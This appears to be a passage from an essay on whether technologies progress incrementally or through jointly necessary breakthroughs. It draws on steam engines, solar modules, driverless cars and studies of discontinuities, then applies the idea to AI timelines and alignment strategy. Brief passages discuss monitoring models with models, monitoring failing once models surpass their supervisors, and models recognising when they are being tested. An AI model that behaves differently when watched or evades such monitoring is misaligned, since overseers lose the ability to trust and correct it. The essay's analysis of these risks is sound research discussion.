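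The other gains came from many smaller changes. Smeaton built a test engine and varied one part at a time. Cornish mines had to import coal by sea, so their owners cared a lot about efficiency. In 1811 they began to pay for a monthly report on each engine's design and duty. Engineers copied what worked and mostly stopped patenting their improvements. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9% before 1813 to under 1% over the next forty years. Nuvolari found that duty rose fastest between 1811 and 1846.

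These engineers had no sound theory of why high-pressure steam saved fuel. Palmer calculated from his own theory that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and he concluded that the Cornish reports must be wrong. Chris Olah used steam power as a comparison for a fairly easy version of alignment. Steam power was incremental in that every gain in duty cut someone's coal bill, but it still needed one invention that small adjustments could not produce.

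### Solar modules

The cost of solar power fell without any comparable single invention. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, studied silicon solar panels, whose cost per watt of capacity fell from $29.07 in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They wrote an equation for the cost and used it to estimate how much each cause contributed to the fall.

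| Cause | Change from 1980 to 2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Share of whole fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient modules | 8% to 15.2% | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | n/a | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | $126 to $26 per kg | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Thinner wafers and less wasted silicon | 84% less silicon per unit of area | 15% | 8% | 14% |
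| Larger wafers | 90 to 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 1 to 1,000 megawatts a year | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer faulty products | 75% to 95% usable | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | n/a | −5% | 4% | −4% |

Each cause accounts for less than a quarter of the total fall in costs. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this may explain why costs fell so steadily, because a delay in one area mattered little while the others kept improving.

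The exact shares depend on the method, because the causes multiply each other's effects. The equation divides every cost by the module's efficiency, so raising efficiency from 8% to 15.2% always cuts the cost per watt by 47%. That would have saved $13.77 per watt if it had been the only change after 1980, but only 97 cents if it had come after all the other changes. Kavlak and colleagues attribute $6.30 per watt of the savings to efficiency, using a formula that divides the combined effects among the causes.

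Measuring the fall in dollars also gives the early years most of the weight. The years from 2001 to 2012 account for only 11% of the dollars saved but 40% of the halvings in cost, so larger factories mattered more than their 11% share of the overall fall suggests. Gregory Nemet had earlier attributed 46% of the fall up to 2001 to factory size, compared with 8% in this analysis. He found that a few causes dominated, so even the conclusion that solar progress came from many small improvements depends partly on the cost equation.

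Solar modules could improve this way because people bought them at every stage. Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59% of the fall in module costs to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning from routine production. They estimate that about 60% of the fall depended on policies that expanded the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity. These policies gave partial credit to modules that might otherwise have been too expensive to sell in large numbers.

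### Driverless cars

Driverless cars also improved gradually, but most of the value came late. In 1995, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a 2,850-mile trip across the United States, while researchers worked the brakes and accelerator. In 2004, DARPA, the American military research agency, organised a desert race of about 140 miles. No vehicle finished, and the best covered about seven miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

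Driverless taxis took longer to arrive than the few years someone might have predicted by extrapolating from these results. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. Much of the work in between was on handling rare situations, such as unusual roadworks or a person behaving unpredictably.

Rare driving situations matter little while a human is ready to take over. A car that needs help once every thousand miles is a useful assistant. Without drivers, a fleet covering a million miles a week would run into a thousand such situations each week, and a tenfold improvement would still leave a hundred. Driver assistance is therefore an incremental problem, while removing the driver is close to a conjunctive one, because the car has to handle nearly everything it meets. Rare situations are also slow to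 learn from. The same fleet would take ten weeks on average to meet a situation that occurs once in ten million miles, though engineers can simulate it sooner if they think of it.

Waymo made the problem more incremental by limiting where its cars drive. A car that can handle Phoenix can earn fares there before it can handle snow. Remote staff can also advise a car when it gets stuck. By 2026, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. But even its 200 million miles of driving provide limited evidence about the rarest and worst events. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would average only two or three deaths over the same distance.

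### How links between parts slow progress

The cost of solar modules fell by about 20% each time the total capacity ever produced doubled. Many technologies follow a similar *power law*, in which each doubling of experience cuts the cost by the same percentage. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) proposed a model that explains this pattern and relates the rate of progress to how strongly the parts of a design depend on each other.

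In the simplest version, a technology has several components, each with its own cost. Changing a component affects d components in total, itself and d − 1 others. Each attempt at improvement has three steps:

1. Choose a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for all d components that the change affects.
3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

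After many attempts, the total cost is roughly proportional to

t^(−1/(γd)),

where t is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If any cost between zero and the maximum is equally likely, γ is 1.

For example, suppose γ = 1, each component's maximum cost is 1, and every component's cost has already fallen to 0.1. If a component affects only itself, a new random cost is lower 10% of the time. If two components are linked, their new costs must total less than 0.2, which happens 0.2²/2, or 2%, of the time. With three, the new costs must total less than 0.3, which happens 0.3³/6, or 0.45%, of the time. The table shows how these chances shrink when the costs halve again.

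| Components affected by each change (d) | Chance of improvement at a cost of 0.1 each | Chance at 0.05 each | Cost after attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% of before | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 71% | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.45% | 0.06% | 79% | 8 times |
| 4 | 0.11% | 0.007% | 84% | 16 times |

With ten linked components, halving the cost would take about a thousand times as many attempts. The total number of components doesn't change the long-run rate of progress, though progress takes longer to start when there are more of them.

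The model therefore replaces the choice between incremental and conjunctive with a scale. When d is 1, engineers can improve each part separately, as the thief in Simon's example can set each dial of the defective safe. As d rises, more parts have to turn out well in the same attempt, as the dials do in the safe that doesn't click. But the model never becomes fully conjunctive, because every reduction in cost counts and a cheap part can make up for an expensive one.

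In most real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. The long-run rate of improvement then depends on the component whose easiest route to improvement is the hardest. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components. When four of them tied as the slowest to improve, the total cost fell fairly steadily. When one component was much slower than the rest, it came to dominate the total cost, which stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply. A technology can therefore progress in jumps even if every attempt to improve it is the same kind of blind trial.

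McNerney and colleagues proposed tests of the model but did not carry them out. A 20% fall in cost per doubling of production implies that γ × d is about 3, if production is a fair measure of attempts. This could mean three linked components that are easy to improve or a single component that is hard to improve, and nobody has a good way to measure γ separately. The model also assumes that engineers guess at random, which they don't. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that this model and similar ones leave out the exchange between science and technology.

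The model also keeps the links between components fixed, but Watt's condenser changed them. Earlier steam engines heated and cooled the same cylinder. Watt's engine did the cooling in a separate vessel, so engineers could improve the heating and the cooling without harming either. An invention can therefore matter more for the later improvements it makes possible than for its immediate gain.

### How often technologies jump

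AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress in 38 trends, far more than the about five the group had counted before the study was complete.

The size of a jump is again measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years that passed. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, an advance to 800 represents 100 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the new point clearly departed from a well-established trend.

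Of the 88 jumps, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, which Grace (2020) describes in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
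| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
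| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from steady progress towards a goal with two requirements. Aeroplanes became faster every year, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' 1903 aeroplane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. The missile is similar, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to coast across an ocean. Someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted that jump.

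The count also depends on the choice of measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy for a given weight, but not clearly in energy for a given cost. Measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. The shape of the trend line also affects how large a jump appears. If ship sizes were growing at an increasing rate, as the Royal Navy's seemed to be, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

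A large, robust jump occurred in 32% of the trends, but this is not the rate for technology in general, because the researchers were deliberately looking for jumps. They started from about ninety suggestions, many of them from social media and a public bounty, and also searched the internet for graphs with abrupt changes (AI Impacts, 2019). Even so, large, robust jumps made up only 14% of all progress in the average trend. The study's AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years. But growth changed sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, so a jump may be a sign of faster progress to come.

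The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged, mostly from their Wikipedia articles, that 12 of them had seen a big jump. He assumed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that, of the seven likely big jumps both had examined, three met the standard, which is close to Sempere's assumption. But the list included fields as broad as robotics, which are more likely than a single technology to contain at least one jump, so the rate for individual technologies may be well below 8%.

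### Hindsight and missing failures

People usually decide whether a technology was incremental or conjunctive after they know how it turned out. Driverless cars looked nearly finished after the 2005 race, looked stuck a decade later, and in 2026 look like steady accumulation. These judgments changed as people learned which problems had remained in 2005.

A commenter on Sempere's post thought that almost any development looks continuous in hindsight. Someone who searches long enough can find a measure that rose smoothly beforehand, even if only a few specialists were watching it and none knew it would matter. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. Sempere answered that he had not looked for smooth measures, and that he counted radar as a jump even though engineers had improved it in stages. This supports his own count,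 but a forecaster who relies on other people's histories can't easily tell how they chose their measures.

Abandoned projects are also missing from most histories. Suppose inventors start 100 incremental projects and 100 conjunctive ones, and 60 of the incremental projects succeed but only 10 of the conjunctive ones do. Someone who studies the 70 successes will find that 86% were incremental, though only half of all the projects started were. The share among all projects started matters to a forecaster assessing a project that might still fail. Incremental projects are more likely to leave a record even when they stop early, because they have already sold something.

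A history of driverless cars based only on Waymo's success would make the long period of accumulation look much less risky for companies than it was. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company Cruise in 2024.

The two main kinds of evidence are biased in opposite directions. Cost curves like the one for solar modules exist only for technologies that people kept making for decades, so they overrepresent steady accumulation. Lists of famous breakthroughs overrepresent jumps because a sudden advance is easier to remember than many small ones.

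## How to tell which structure a problem has and act on it

To use the distinction in a forecast or a research plan, people have to classify a problem without the benefit of hindsight. Four questions can help:

1. Does a partial solution have value?
2. Can more of one requirement make up for less of another?
3. Can people test the parts separately?
4. Have earlier lists of requirements shrunk because some items proved unnecessary?

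Each "yes" makes a long list of requirements less daunting for a different reason, so the answers can differ. Two claims illustrate this. The first, about AI capabilities, is that AI will soon replace all of a developer's AI researchers. The second, about alignment, is that developers can keep a superintelligence under control with their current methods.

In an 80,000 Hours interview with Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research nonprofit Resolution, described how companies train models to have a good character, use models to help supervise models, and monitor them closely for bad behaviour.

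### Applying the tests

To judge whether a partial solution has value, a forecaster can ask how useful the work would be if it stopped today. Partly automated AI research would be very useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and AI that helped with only one of these would still save time. Partial control of a superintelligence, however, might be of little use. Developers who train a weak model by mistake can notice and try again, as Irving points out, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

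Some requirements for AI research can compensate for each other. An AI with poor judgment about which experiments to run could run many more, if computing power is cheap and the results are easy to check. The alignment methods can also compensate for each other while people can still check a model's work, since monitoring can detect a model whose character training failed. But Irving expects models that surpass people to do much of their own supervision, which they will do well only if their character is good. If character training fails at that point, supervision may fail too.

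People can test an AI's skill at each stage of research separately, though Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect choosing ideas. Developers can also test each alignment method, but only on models that are not yet superintelligent. Irving gave an example of how such tests can mislead. In about 2022, his team at DeepMind had a model that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote horribly racist poems.

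An item can disappear from a list of requirements because researchers met it or because it was never necessary. Only the second gives a reason to doubt the rest of the list. Some supposed requirements for AI capabilities proved unnecessary. For example, language models became much better at reasoning without the new designs that some sceptics thought they needed. The evidence for alignment is more mixed. Evan Hubinger now thinks that learning to predict text is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals of its own, but models have begun to recognise when they are being tested, which makes the other dangers harder to rule out.

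| Question | Replacing AI researchers | Controlling a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a partial solution have value? | Yes, it speeds up research | Little, if the first serious failure is irreversible |
| Can requirements make up for each other? | Yes, where results are easy to check | Yes, until models surpass their supervisors |
| Can people test the parts separately? | Mostly, but judgment is hard to test | Only on weaker models |
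| Have past lists shrunk? | Yes | A little |

The answers for AI research mostly suggest an incremental problem, partly because the first one describes a different goal. Speeding up research is incremental, but replacing every researcher is conjunctive if a company has to keep people for any stage AI can't do. For alignment, the first two answers conflict even for the same goal.

When the tests disagree, the value of a partial solution should decide the classification, because the definition depends on it. The other tests help show how hard the problem is. Simon's defective safe is conjunctive, but it is easy to open because it clicks at each correct number. Testing alignment methods on weaker models also gives feedback, but that feedback is sometimes misleading, like a click at the wrong number.

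### Indicators that could separate the timelines

Forecasters who disagree about AGI may still expect similar things over the next few years. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brings together two groups who published opposing views in April 2025. One expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research, while the other expects gradual change because AI has to learn from the real world and people take time to adopt it. At a workshop that July, members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and didn't find any.

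Both groups thought that AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029, so neither outcome would show which group was right. They also agreed that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. The AI-generated mathematics of 2026 has already put that prediction in doubt.

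*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that the share of AI research done by AI would be the most direct evidence about whether progress is likely to accelerate, but that companies keep the best data private. A larger share also doesn't guarantee faster progress, because AI may have to do more of the work just to maintain the current pace.

A forecaster should compare the share of research work that AI does with the speed of progress. If both rise together, the gains from automation are adding up. If only the share rises, some other requirement is probably holding research back. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate suggests that both are rising, at least on tasks with clear answers.

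Chan and colleagues propose metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track, and consider them most useful in combination. They would be especially concerned, for instance, if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work. They also propose tracking how researchers spend their time, because if checking AI output takes up all the hours that AI saves, checking is what limits their progress. Finally, they suggest comparing how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research, because safety is harder to measure and may therefore be harder to accelerate.

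Another useful indicator is the gap between the length of tasks AI can do with moderate reliability and the length it can do with high reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast was closer to hours or days. If the length at 90% catches up with the length at 50%, AI can take on long projects without someone having to check and repeat its work.

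An indicator can become hard to measure when it matters most. Cotra expected the 50% time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours near the top of her likely range. Recent models have reached about a working week, but METR needed longer tasks to measure this.

Randomised trials can measure AI's effect on real work more directly. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* describes mixed results so far. A METR trial in 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, while a later one suggested a speedup but had problems with its method. Cotra wants many more trials, including some inside AI companies.

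### Where extra effort helps most

If a project has three independent requirements with a 90%, 90% and 20% chance of being met, adding ten percentage points to the weakest raises the chance of success from 16.2% to 24.3%, while adding ten to one of the others raises it only to 18%. The gain from improving the weakest requirement is 4.5 times as large, so it is the better one to work on unless the same ten-point improvement takes more than 4.5 times as much effort.

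In an incremental problem, effort should go where it produces the most improvement. If raising the weak part by ten points takes four times as much effort as raising a strong part by ten, one should improve the strong part if the problem is incremental but the weak part if it is conjunctive.

Adding people also helps more when a problem is incremental, because they can improve different parts and each improvement adds to the result. In a conjunctive problem, newcomers help much less if they can work only on the parts that are already strong. Irving makes a related argument about AI safety researchers. He thinks many, though not all, of those at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits, because the companies already have so many that one more adds less.

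### Which stage to try first

The order of the stages matters if work stops at the first failure. Suppose each of the three stages takes one unit of work. Starting with the stage least likely to succeed takes 1 + 0.2 + (0.2 × 0.9), or 1.38 units on average. The reverse order takes 1 + 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.9), or 2.71. The chance of success is 16.2% either way, so over many such projects, each success would take about 8.5 units of work in the first order and about 16.7 in the second.

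This argument comes from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), he described how he used to do the easy parts of a project first, then reach a hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan. He recommended starting with the task that provides the most information for the time it takes.

If people discover a failure only at the end of a task, they should start with the task that has the highest chance of failure per hour. This isn't always the task least likely to succeed, because that task may also be slow. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the easy task takes 246 minutes on average, and starting with the hard one takes 252. If the hard task took only two hours, it should come first.

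People can often see that a task is failing before they finish it. Steinhardt modelled this by assuming a constant failure rate within each task, which is

ln(1/p) / T,

where p is the chance of success and T is the time the task takes. The rate is 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the four-hour one, so the hard task should now come first by a small margin.

Running a small test first can save more than putting the stages in a better order. Before preparing a large dataset, a researcher can download and inspect a few thousand examples. A researcher can also fake the output of a difficult component to see whether the rest of the system would work if that component were perfect. In the three-stage project, a test that used 0.1 units of resources and reliably showed whether the weakest stage would succeed would cut the average total from 1.38 units to 0.64.

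Steinhardt's main evidence was his own experience. He had made little progress for over a year, and after adopting the approach he finished a project every four months on average, though other changes also helped.

His advice assumes that a failure wastes only time. Developers should look early for signs that an alignment method will fail on a superintelligence, but they shouldn't build one to test the method.

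### Spreading research across several approaches

Researchers can pursue several approaches at once when nobody knows which structure a problem has. The organisation Resolution describes its work as a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets. All of them could fail, but any success would give people more confidence, before anyone trained a superintelligence, that it would be aligned. Resolution raised $160 million in its first couple of months and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

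Ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, would have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. As with layered safeguards, the benefit is smaller if the projects share an assumption that could be wrong. If the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each project has a 20% chance of success when it is true and no chance when it is false, the chance of at least one success falls to 45%.

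Irving thinks AI companies neglect theory because they have so often succeeded by experimenting. He also expects theory to be unusually easy to automate, since AI can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs. Even a failed project can be useful if it shows that an alignment method faces a fundamental obstacle, which could move money to other methods or justify slowing down.

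The case for broad experimental work is also strong. It improves the systems people use now and may be enough if alignment is incremental. Irving thinks the companies' mixture of methods could work. Experiments can also reveal requirements that nobody had thought to list, as the discovery of fission did for the atomic bomb.

Some evidence from structural biology suggests that trying uncertain options pays off. *Exploit or Explore?* examines how labs in that field divided their resources. In its simulations, the labs' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored. But a lab that fails to find a molecule's structure can try again, while developers who fail to align a superintelligence may not get another chance.

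### Whether to buy time

Someone who mistakes a conjunctive problem for an incremental one may keep improving parts that already work. In alignment, this could lead a company to deploy a system that lacks something essential. Someone who makes the opposite mistake may pass up useful gains while waiting for a complete solution, or delay the benefits of AI unnecessarily.

How bad each mistake would be matters as well as how likely it is. Suppose a disaster would be 20 times as bad as a delay. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that alignment still lacks an essential requirement and carrying on would end in disaster. A delay would halve that chance of disaster.

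| Policy | Cost if nothing essential is missing | Cost if something essential is missing | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Delay | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Find out first, then delay only if necessary | 0 | 11 | 3.3 |

Delay is the better choice here, even though it would probably prove unnecessary. With these figures, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 10%. Learning how hard alignment is before deciding would be better still, so research on that question has value even if it solves nothing, provided the answer is reliable and arrives in time.

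Irving thinks governments should slow AI development now. He expects superintelligence in two or three years, though he accepts that it could take 10 to 20. He thinks a delay would sacrifice less than people fear, because businesses have only begun to learn how to use existing models and could spend ten years finding new uses for them. Even a pause of a few months could help by giving developers time to try safer algorithms that are two to ten times slower. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to slow development.

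The AI Futures Project proposed a longer delay in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that this would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it poses. Companies would keep improving AI slowly and share everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that the pace should change as people learn how difficult alignment is.

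The main objection is that the agreement might not last. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that it would depend on both governments staying convinced that very rapid progress was too dangerous, even as presidents and public opinion changed. In the example above, a delay with a one in ten chance of preventing a disaster would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster was above 50%. A failed agreement could also make matters worse. The blogger hardlyworking1 notes in *Executive summary* that the START nuclear treaties fell apart after about thirty years, and that a similar collapse would restart the race to superintelligence. Plan A favors building superintelligence earlier under good conditions over building it later in a chaotic race.

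Others want a longer or stricter delay. One commenter on Plan A warned that limits on large data centres would not be enough if researchers published an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict the sharing of such ideas. Kokotajlo replied that restricting them would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A does try to slow the development of better algorithms. Another commenter preferred to restrict computing power, and thought this alone could often provide a delay of 15 to 30 years.

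*A short summary of AI 2040* treats Plan S, which would stop AI from becoming more capable for much longer, as a serious alternative to Plan A. It says the choice depends partly on whether more capable models would help researchers make AI safe. If researchers can find the missing requirements only by studying such models, a complete halt would prevent them from doing so. If theory or experiments on existing models would be enough, building more capable ones would add danger for little benefit.
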